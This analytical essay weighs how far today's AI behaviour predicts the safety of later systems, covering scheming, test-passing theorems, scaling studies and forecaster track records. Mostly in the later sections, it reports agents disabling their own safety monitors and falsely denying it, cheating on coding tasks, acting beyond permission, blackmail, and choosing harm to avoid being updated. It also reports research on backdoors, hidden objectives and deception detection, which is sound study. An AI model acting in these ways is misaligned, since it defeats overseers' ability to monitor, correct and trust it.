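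How much this matters depends on how quickly developers learn. If each of ten generations of dangerous AI has an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk is about 18%. If developers learn enough from each generation to halve the chance for the next, the total risk falls to about 4%.

Behaviour can also change suddenly while ability grows smoothly. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will attempt a takeover only when the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and then tries. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and the company would probably catch it. The commenter was not sure what the company could do next to make the AI safe at higher levels. Barak replied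 that there would be many copies of the AI, and AIs from other companies, and that people would probably detect some of their attempts.

Someone who appears to be Kokotajlo took a position between the two. He expected progress to be continuous but fast. He would agree that people had several chances to learn if he thought AIs would repeatedly take over a company's data centre, or win its leaders' trust and abuse it, and then get caught. But he didn't expect this to happen before the first attempt that could succeed. He asked Barak which failures would come early enough for people to survive them and still be similar enough to the fatal one to help prevent it.

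Asking whether safety lessons carry over is more useful than asking whether progress is continuous. A chatbot that flatters its users is an early failure, but fixing it may do little to stop a later AI from seizing a data centre. An AI that tried to seize a data centre and failed would be much more informative, because it would have had a real opportunity, even though the world was not at stake.

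Some present-day evidence would also change worried people's expectations. When Barak asked for an example, one commenter said that AI companies should get failures close to zero on safety tasks their models can already do. That would "substantially" change the commenter's expectations, though probably not the overall conclusion. Another commenter warned against aiming for zero, because developers might then mistake fewer visible failures for a solution to the underlying problem.

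### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For instance, uranium sustains a nuclear chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. Jacob Steinhardt (2022) applied this idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He expected models to keep gaining new abilities as they grew, as they had when they became able to learn a task from a few examples, so he thought present trends would be an unreliable guide to later systems.

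Steinhardt argued in a companion essay that experimental findings nonetheless generalise surprisingly far. His best example was the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a neural network. Researchers discovered these in 2013. Networks had changed a great deal since then, but as far as he knew they all still had the weakness, and the main partial remedy was still to train them on such inputs. He also drew on biology, where researchers in the mid-twentieth century studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought these were too simple to be worth studying. Their work helped to found molecular biology, and much of what biologists learned from single-celled bacteria also applied to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

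The two essays are compatible. A finding carries over when the mechanism behind it is still present in the larger system, and Steinhardt admitted that the mechanism is often obvious only in hindsight. A commenter objected that the biologists already knew a lot about humans and were looking for what they shared with bacteria. Aliens who had never seen a human might study the same bacteria and conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

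Steinhardt's adversarial examples are a weakness that persisted, so they are good evidence that some problems found in small models will remain in large ones. They don't show that a problem absent from small models will stay absent. Steinhardt also made an exception for the case that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares. He agreed that nobody could rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than humans, and thought the aim should be to avoid ever producing one.

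### What happens as models get larger

Researchers have since compared small and large models directly, and the results depend on the problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier findings on how problems change with model size. Larger models tend to estimate more accurately how likely they are to be right, but in several studies they flattered users more. In one family of image-processing models, increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from 7 billion to 72 billion cut one kind of error from 27.5% to 4.7% but raised a form of flattery from 72.4% to 95.3%. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

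Canale also measures how much work it takes to keep a model safe as it grows. For each risk, the effort that a given method needs to reach a fixed standard is modelled as

B(N) = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model and a and α are constants. If the budget for safety grows in proportion to N, an exponent α below 1 means that the work gets relatively easier, and one above 1 means that it gets harder. In tests on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences, though both problems were getting harder faster near the top of the range. The results for flattery were inconclusive. Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Training removed it quickly when the trainers knew the trigger, but when they didn't, it survived at four of the five sizes.

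Canale proves that small models can give a falsely reassuring exponent when the total effort is a sum of several such terms. For example, suppose that the total is 100N^0.5 + N^1.2, with N = 1 for the smallest model. Measuring the trend around that size would give an exponent of about 0.51. But the second term grows faster, and at a million times the size the exponent is about 1.2. The early trend would suggest that effort grows more slowly than model size, when in the long run it grows faster.

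Something similar has happened with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it misbehave more widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models and finds a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how badly this training affects it. The smallest models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, showed almost no effect, and a model with 671 billion showed the largest. Anyone who tested only the small models would have wrongly concluded that the training was fairly safe. But 13 is a small sample, the few very large models account for most of the correlation, and one model with 20 billion parameters did not fit the trend.

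Safety can also improve with size. *aiXamine* (2026) finds that models seem to need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviours, and that above that minimum, the safety training method matters more than size. So testing small models can make a method look either better or worse than it is.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that a method has fixed the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the bad data. The treated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. This supports the commenter who worried that developers would mistake fewer visible failures for a solution, and weakens the argument from OpenAI's record of patching. Still, researchers found the hidden misbehaviour by looking for it in models too weak to do much harm.

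The size of the gap between the weaker and stronger models seems to matter too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used one model's preferences to train another. A model with 7 billion parameters improved more when its teacher was the same size than when the teacher had only 1.5 billion. The larger teacher was presumably also a better one, so the gap may not fully explain the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to the question developers face. It trains a forecaster on how 12 weaker models behaved after various kinds of training, then tests whether the forecaster can predict the behaviour of 5 stronger models on new data.

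All of these experiments compare systems that people could safely switch off. They can show how well findings usually carry over from one size to the next, which helps in judging step 6 of the argument, but they can't directly test whether findings will carry over in the same way to an AI that could take over.

### A toy model of relevance

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how much results from present systems might change expectations about later ones. One number describes how well aligned present systems turn out to be, and another describes the same for the first systems that could take over. Both are measured in standard deviations from what someone expected, and they are assumed to be jointly normal with correlation r. If present systems turn out one standard deviation better than expected, the estimate for later systems improves by r standard deviations, and its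 variance falls by a fraction r².

With r = 0.2, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the variance falls by 4%, a small but nonzero change. Only the surprising part of a result moves the estimate, so good behaviour that someone fully expected leaves their estimate where it was.

Suppose each generation of AI has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and earlier generations affect later ones only through those in between. The correlation across n steps is then 0.9ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that someone starts with a 30% probability that the later systems will be aligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, then sees a result one standard deviation better than expected.

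| Steps to the dangerous systems | Correlation | Variance removed | New probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 35% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 81% | under 0.1% |

On these assumptions, a good result ten generations before the dangerous systems deserves some weight, and the same result one generation before them should be nearly conclusive. Someone could therefore reasonably learn little from the models of 2023 and much more from those of 2026, as long as they say roughly how far away they think the dangerous systems are.

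Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the bottom row. They could accept a correlation of 0.9 for every step but the last and give the last one 0.3, because that is when the AI could first take over. A good result from ten generations before the dangerous one would then lower the 30% only to 26%, and one from the generation just before it only to 19%. Barak thinks the last step is much like the others. The two sides' estimates would differ most over the final few generations, when each new result ought to matter a great deal to Barak but fairly little to Yudkowsky and Soares.

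Assuming that influence passes only through neighbouring generations may make early evidence look too weak. If developers keep using one training method, a discovery about it could apply directly to a much later system, as the discovery of adversarial examples did. But the normal distribution may lead us to overrate late evidence, because it treats the relationship between generations as equally reliable everywhere. Newton's laws show how such an assumption can be wrong, since they are extremely reliable at ordinary speeds but fail near the speed of light.

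## What good and bad behaviour in today's models shows

The estimates so far have treated a good test result as a sign of safety, if sometimes a weak one. They leave out *scheming*, in which an AI with aims its developers never intended behaves well on purpose until it can pursue those aims without being stopped. A scheming AI would try to pass the tests, because failing them would ruin its chances of achieving its aims.

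The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called the moment when the pretence ends a *treacherous turn*. Developers might keep an AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it cooperates for long enough. A safe AI will cooperate, but so will an unsafe one that is clever enough to see that misbehaving would get it changed or shut down and that waiting would better serve its goals. Bostrom also imagined this misleading a whole industry. For years, each smarter generation of AI causes fewer accidents than the last, and engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer, which holds only until a generation is smart enough to behave well while it waits for a chance to misbehave.

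To scheme successfully, an AI needs to have aims that reach beyond its current task, know that people are judging it, and be able to hide its aims consistently. An AI with the aims but not the skill to hide them would reveal them, which would warn people. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* argues that companies would respond to a model caught scheming by withdrawing it, training the behaviour away or showing their models that they don't gain from scheming. Scheming that lasts would therefore begin at about the level of ability where it can succeed. Even if this is right, people should catch some clumsy attempts before then, so a long record without any would be mild evidence against scheming.

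### A theorem about passing tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the idea into a theorem. The AI has some hidden alignment θ, which determines how likely it is to take each action given the interaction so far and any clue about whether it is in a test. The theorem assumes that:

1. the evaluators see the AI's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions;
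2. the AI's behaviour may depend on clues that it is in a test;
3. two different alignments, θ and θ′, produce identical behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

It follows that P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of data D that the test could produce, so nobody can use behaviour in that test to tell the two apart. This is because the probability of any recorded interaction is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the AI's moves. The evaluator's moves have the same probabilities in both cases, and by assumption 3 so do the AI's.

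Philosophers call this *observational equivalence*, meaning that two theories give the same probability to everything anyone has observed or can observe so far. The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and the theorem does not show how likely a real model is to satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that tests are still useful for finding faults.

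To show that such an AI can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow the rules when its prompt plainly signalled a test. It complied perfectly then, but less reliably when the prompt only implied a test. Ordinary training produced this behaviour, but Santos-Grueiro intended it, so the result doesn't show that it arises by accident.

In a toy example from the paper, an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava, and the bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. All three get a perfect score, so the score doesn't show whether a system is safe, is fragile, or deliberately behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

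The paper also limits how different an AI's behaviour can be in tests and in real use. Let V be the largest difference, between the two settings, in the probability of any kind of action. Let I be the information that the AI's surroundings give it about which setting it is in, measured in nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69). If the two settings are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the AI's only clue about whether it is being tested is a signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. A model that never misbehaved in tests could then misbehave in at most about 10% of real cases. Realistic tests are therefore useful, but they don't remove the clue that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares, which is a real opportunity to take over.

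Passing tests can still lower the overall risk. Suppose someone considers three possibilities for a new model, which then passes a demanding test.

| The model | Probability before | Chance of passing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is safe | 70% | 0.9 | 79% |
| Has dangerous aims and hides them badly | 20% | 0.4 | 10% |
| Has dangerous aims and hides them perfectly | 10% | 0.9 | 11% |

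The chance that the model is dangerous has fallen from 30% to 21%, but a safe model is still seven times as likely as a perfect schemer. Good behaviour is therefore evidence against only some kinds of misalignment. If the model passes many more tests of this kind, the middle row will shrink to almost nothing and the chance of danger will level off at one in eight, all of it from perfect schemers.

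### The colleague with the cookies

Barnett and colleagues think this sort of reasoning would also justify absurd suspicions. They say that, without specific evidence, it is implausible that a friendly AI has murderous plans, just as it is implausible that a coworker has poisoned their home-made cookies. But that comparison depends on poisoners being rare, so it doesn't show that friendliness is evidence against a plot. If a scheming AI would be just as friendly as a safe one, someone who thought an AI had a 10% chance of scheming should still think so after seeing it be friendly.

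A better argument relies on "specific evidence". A real poisoner would probably have a grudge, a supply of poison or a previous victim, so if investigators looked for these and found none, they should be less suspicious. Likewise, a lack of evidence that an AI has a hidden aim should reduce suspicion, but only if somebody has done a search that would probably have found such an aim.

Friendly words are especially weak evidence because developers train for them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a model is trained until it tells users it is friendly. It adds that talking like a sea captain doesn't make a model a sea captain. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be "95 percent nice", because many different motives could produce that behaviour.

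### Why a million conversations are not a million tests

Barnett and colleagues also note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting. But these conversations are far from independent, because a model with a hidden aim would have that aim in all of them.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If each pair of n observations has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

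n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million conversations are worth about 100 independent ones. A billion are worth about 100 as well, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Testing a differently trained model, or putting the same model in a really new situation, would add more than another billion ordinary chats.

Conversations with no observed failures give some evidence about how often similar conversations fail. If a million independent conversations contained no failures, the failure rate in that mix of situations would probably be below three in a million, assuming somebody would have noticed a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed because laboratory tests can't anticipate everything. A reasoning model analyses how users respond to an AI to work out whether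 it did something wrong. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it relies on users' reactions, so it can miss deception they don't notice.

### Six cases and what they support

Bad behaviour needs the same treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of case in their supplement:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail, lied about its goals, hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware.
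2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
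6. Several chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases with psychosis or suicide attempts following.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases match the theory that AIs have alien drives and contradict the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The cases do contradict the second theory, at least if "nice" means reliably nice. However, few of them would surprise someone who expects developers to find and fix faults one version at a time. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to fake a pass, and one rewarded for users' approval may learn to flatter them, including users who are losing touch with reality. People warned about such failures long before chatbots, so cases 3, 5 and 6 do little to favour either alien drives or the step-by-step view over the other (the Bayes factor is fairly close to 1).

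The first two cases look more like scheming, but researchers built the situations to elicit it. Anthropic reported that in the final version of Opus 4 the most extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke, though still more common than in earlier models. The step-by-step view predicts the improvement between the early and final versions, but it less easily explains the increase from one generation to the next.

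Barnett and colleagues reply that all six failings are human ones, and rare. S.K., a commenter on their essay, disputes how human they are. According to S.K., Grok's outbursts followed a faulty instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentions several models' unexplained fascination with spirals. The supplement has other odd examples, which are better evidence of behaviour unlike a person's than the famous six. Conversations between models drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

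The argument about training data supports Barnett and colleagues. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts, including helpfulness and honesty. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that a machine's intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process. Developers therefore can't assume that it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would.

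Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about this, it is less comforting than they suggest. They say that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. answers that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. Whether AIs are humanlike is a separate question from whether they are safe, and the six cases bear more on the first.

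Yudkowsky and Soares have a consistency problem here too. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they answer evidence that a model's good traits tend to occur together by saying that language models switch easily between personas, and that the machinery choosing the persona is what matters. But then "MechaHitler" is also a persona, and is no better evidence about that machinery than the friendly assistant is. They could reasonably reply that a model that changes personas so readily has no stable goodness underneath. But that makes the *variation* between situations the evidence, so the good behaviour has to be counted along with the bad.

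### The incidents of 2026

The 2025 cases were mostly things models said, or did in laboratory scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company with no part in the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* says the models were looking for the test's answers. It also lists several mitigating factors: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been badly set up.

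The essay also notes that critics of the old fears had said language models don't have goals, and that a model imitating a nice assistant will be nice. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, called this a temporary reprieve. It predicted that companies would want AIs that could carry out long tasks and would train them on success, which would give the AIs goals based on success. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, also helped write the scenario, but it is easy to check that the prediction came first. This was a *novel prediction*, one made beforehand that contradicted a rival theory, and it deserves more credit than an explanation found afterwards.

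The credit is only relative to that particular rival. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the models "rogue". She blamed faulty reward functions in an AI doing a task it had been told to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a similar account in an essay that Forlini (2026) quotes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. When a scoring program fails to detect a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat, which makes cheating more likely next time. *AI 2027* described much the same mechanism. Khlaaf disagrees with *AI 2027* about where it leads, and the incident can't show which of them is right.

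*What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares the worst incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags. Such tests would destroy many dummies, but that wouldn't show that cars are inherently unsafe. This is a good reason not to use these incidents to estimate how often AI will do harm in normal use. Tests without safeguards are, however, relevant to theories about a model's motives, because those theories concern what it does when nothing restrains it.

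Later disclosures fit the comparison less well. According to Forlini, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026. In one, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In both cases, the model expressed doubts in its written reasoning about whether the action was ethical, then decided to go ahead.

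Two cases from ordinary internal coding work followed a few days later. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve a safety monitor, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One falsely told its user that it hadn't. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company is still deciding whether the cause was overzealous obedience or a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

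Those two explanations predict different behaviour. An over-persistent agent should remove a monitor only when the monitor gets in the way of its task, and should be just as careless with obstacles that have nothing to do with safety. An agent that tends to evade monitoring should target monitors in particular, even when they don't get in the way of its task. The two October cases mostly fit over-persistence, because each agent was following an instruction too far. The false denial is harder to explain as over-persistence, because lying about a finished task doesn't help complete it, but the agent may have been wrong about what it had done. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations for a tendency to evade monitoring, and these should be more informative than a longer list of incidents.

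Pachocki says the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things they had been taught. This suggests that training had given them some specific limits without a general respect for other people's property. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, because they think training shapes only outward behaviour, and only in the situations it covers. Someone who expects gradual correction would say that the training covered too little and that the next round should cover more. Pachocki's report that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports the second view, though an Astra agent removed its monitor and denied having done so.

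Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, emphasise that large groups of agents coordinated over the summer to cheat and to acquire resources. No one had stated beforehand how probable this was under any of the views discussed here, so its Bayes factor depends on estimates people make after the fact. People should be suspicious of their estimates if these favour what they already believed.

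### If bad signs count, so does their absence

Carlsmith's complaint about people's reactions to Sydney rests on a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*, which limits what either side can say about all this. Let T be a theory and S a bad sign that may or may not appear. By the ordinary laws of probability,

P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S).

Someone's probability today is the average of the two probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If one is higher than today's, the other must be lower.

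Suppose the theory has a prior of 20%, and the sign has a 30% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the sign is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. If it appears, the probability of the theory rises to 0.06/0.10 = 60%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.14/0.90, or about 15.6%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15.6% = 20%, as the rule requires.

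If good behaviour in a test is exactly as probable under both theories, bad behaviour in that test must be too, since the two probabilities add up to 1. So someone who says that passing the test means nothing, because a schemer would also pass, can't also say that failing it would have been alarming. The treacherous turn makes good behaviour worthless as evidence only if a scheming AI would never slip. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the slips as support for their view, so they should accept that fewer slips would have counted against it.

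Barnett and colleagues have the same obligation. In November 2025, they offered the lack of plotting in today's models as evidence against the theory. If plotting would therefore have been evidence for it, they should consider the theory somewhat more likely when agents jointly break rules and pursue resources, even though nobody caught these agents planning to kill anyone.

How much the absence of a sign counts against a theory depends on how likely people were to notice the sign. If people would have noticed the sign in the example only half the time, the chance that it appears and is noticed is 15% under the theory and 2.5% otherwise. Noticing it would still raise the theory's probability from 20% to 60%, but hearing nothing would lower it only to about 18%. Forlini reports four incidents from June, three of which OpenAI didn't learn of until August or September, so some of the calm of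 early summer 2026 reflected incidents that OpenAI hadn't yet noticed. Regular disclosure makes silence more informative, and Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI announced plans in September for a disclosure framework.

Carlsmith also infers from this rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise the average of their future probabilities would exceed their present one. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. A person who feels calm today but expects to be frightened by the models of two years from now is breaking the rule and should already be more worried.

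### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt applied this way of thinking to scheming in *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025). He estimated about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, and asked how much of his uncertainty would be gone by the time such AIs arrived.

His estimates for nearer systems were much lower. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, he thought that in 2024 he would have given a model this capable about a 2% chance of being a schemer. In October 2024 he had given about 4% for a considerably more capable model trained in basically the same way. Given these estimates, he should learn little from finding that today's models don't scheme. Even if scheming now would guarantee scheming later, ruling out the 2% would lower his 25% only to 23/98, or about 23.5%.

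Several other observations did surprise him. He had wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat on tasks, because he thought the problem would be easy to fix. He would also have expected models that cheat this much to sometimes cover it up strategically and to be less willing to admit it, but in the spring of 2026 models still generally admitted to cheating when asked directly. The October agent that denied removing its monitor is an exception, though one case doesn't establish a trend.

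Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of scheming before AI can fully automate AI research, mostly because models still write out their reasoning in words, which has little to do with good behaviour. He thinks scheming is much more likely in models that can do long, complicated reasoning in a form people can't read. AI has come a good part of the way to automating research without changing this, so he now thinks unreadable reasoning is less likely to arrive before full automation. Overall, he came to see the technical problem as easier at a given level of ability, but he also expected a worse response from the world, with companies handling the risk less competently than he had hoped.

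### Experiments that can tell the theories apart

Santos-Grueiro's theorem leaves researchers with two options. They can change the conditions until a safe model and a scheming one should behave differently, or they can look at something other than behaviour. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, the last part of a long report on the subject, Carlsmith hoped that clearer theoretical arguments would help people design such experiments.

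The simplest way to test why a model misbehaves is to change its instructions. In one experiment, a model working as a stock trader could trade illegally on inside information. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* suggests that the model was unsure what its employers wanted, and reports that prompts strongly discouraging or encouraging the trade moved the rate of misbehaviour to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, respectively. A model with a strong drive of its own should have been harder to steer, so this is good evidence that the model was confused rather than acting on such a drive. It is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would also obey a clear order while people were watching.

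Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, came closer to testing that. They measured how often OpenAI's models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, across 26 kinds of test. Training the o3 model to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when the researchers strengthened that belief and more when the researchers weakened it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests. A model that is simply honest shouldn't behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, although one that is merely sensitive to context might.

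Other researchers plant a flaw and see whether anyone can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high ratings from the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that aim. The model learned of 52 invented biases in those programs and exploited even some that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data, as one would expect if behaviour alone is often not enough to reveal a model's aim.

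An audit like this can change the probability that a model has a hidden aim in cases where ordinary good behaviour can't. Suppose audits find a hidden aim 75% of the time when there is one and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there isn't. A clean result would then lower a 10% probability of a hidden aim to about 3%. But four teams are far too few to establish the 75% rate, and an aim that arose naturally might be harder to find than one that researchers planted. If audits catch natural aims only half as often, a clean result would lower the probability from 10% to about 7%.

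Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, using examples of honest and deceptive answers. They then tested it on more realistic deceptions, including hiding an insider trade. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, the detector caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers, but they still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. This kind of detector also recognises lies only while a model is telling them, so it could miss a model that is scheming patiently, which may rarely need to lie.

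A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. In the 2026 incidents, the doubts and excuses in the agents' reasoning look like models talking themselves into finishing a task, which points to over-persistence more than a long-term plot. OpenAI tries not to train on this reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to disguise it. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down.

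## What accurate forecasts say about the forecaster

Few people can judge an audit or a deception detector for themselves, so many rely on someone else's overall estimate of the risk. One way to choose whom to trust is to check how each forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

A record of accurate forecasts is evidence about the forecaster's judgement, which is separate from evidence about the theory. If a geologist correctly predicts several elections, we might trust her a little more about volcanoes, even though election results are not evidence about how volcanoes behave.

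### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to him about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel mostly left the arguments about AI alone, and he noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him. His evidence was a list of predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident, including these:

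1. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by his own guess no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default.
2. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In the early 2010s, he put the chance of doom from AI at around 50%, when the usual arguments for it relied on a very sudden rise in AI's abilities. Many researchers have since become less convinced that the rise will be sudden.

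Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate about self-improvement. The nanotechnology prediction is the closest parallel to Yudkowsky's later view of AI, because it too was an unusually confident forecast of doom from a new technology. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made it, and he has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that how people think in their early twenties is a fair guide to how they think later. He added that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly explains why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI, and does not discuss overconfidence.

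Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a balanced survey would surely leave a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his successes. But a list of failures can't show how often someone is wrong. A person who made a hundred bold predictions and got ninety right would still have ten failures to list. The list is good evidence that Yudkowsky has made some large errors with great confidence, but weaker evidence that he does so more than other people who make bold predictions.

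Richard Ngo objected strongly in the comments. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims. Yudkowsky had taken AGI and its dangers seriously long before most people did. The effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, had shifted strongly towards his views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much better evidence than Garfinkel's list. But Yudkowsky's own writing caused some of that shift, so it isn't independent confirmation. The fact that AI became as important as he had expected is more impressive, though it doesn't show how likely AI is to kill everyone.

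Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought this was a separate question from whether to trust his probabilities. Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky gives a claim 90% and other researchers give it 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving the result 30% of the weight produces

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205,

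or about twice what the others believe.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the exact probabilities sometimes matter enormously. Preventing extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, helps only if humanity survives AI. If AI has a 99.99% chance of destroying humanity, that work is worth a ten-thousandth as much as it would be without AI. If the chance is 50%, it is worth half as much. Ngo's advice is therefore better for choosing which ideas to study than for dividing up a budget.

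Yudkowsky's record also contains few near-term predictions about AI's abilities. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that his model wasn't supposed to produce such predictions except in rare cases. He credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Deferring to whoever foresaw the rise of language models would therefore mean moving towards Amodei's 25% rather than Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

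### A tournament with 169 forecasters

Researchers can avoid hand-picked examples by scoring many people on the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 identified people and methods that were much more accurate than the baselines. It also says that extending such methods to long-range questions is an open problem.

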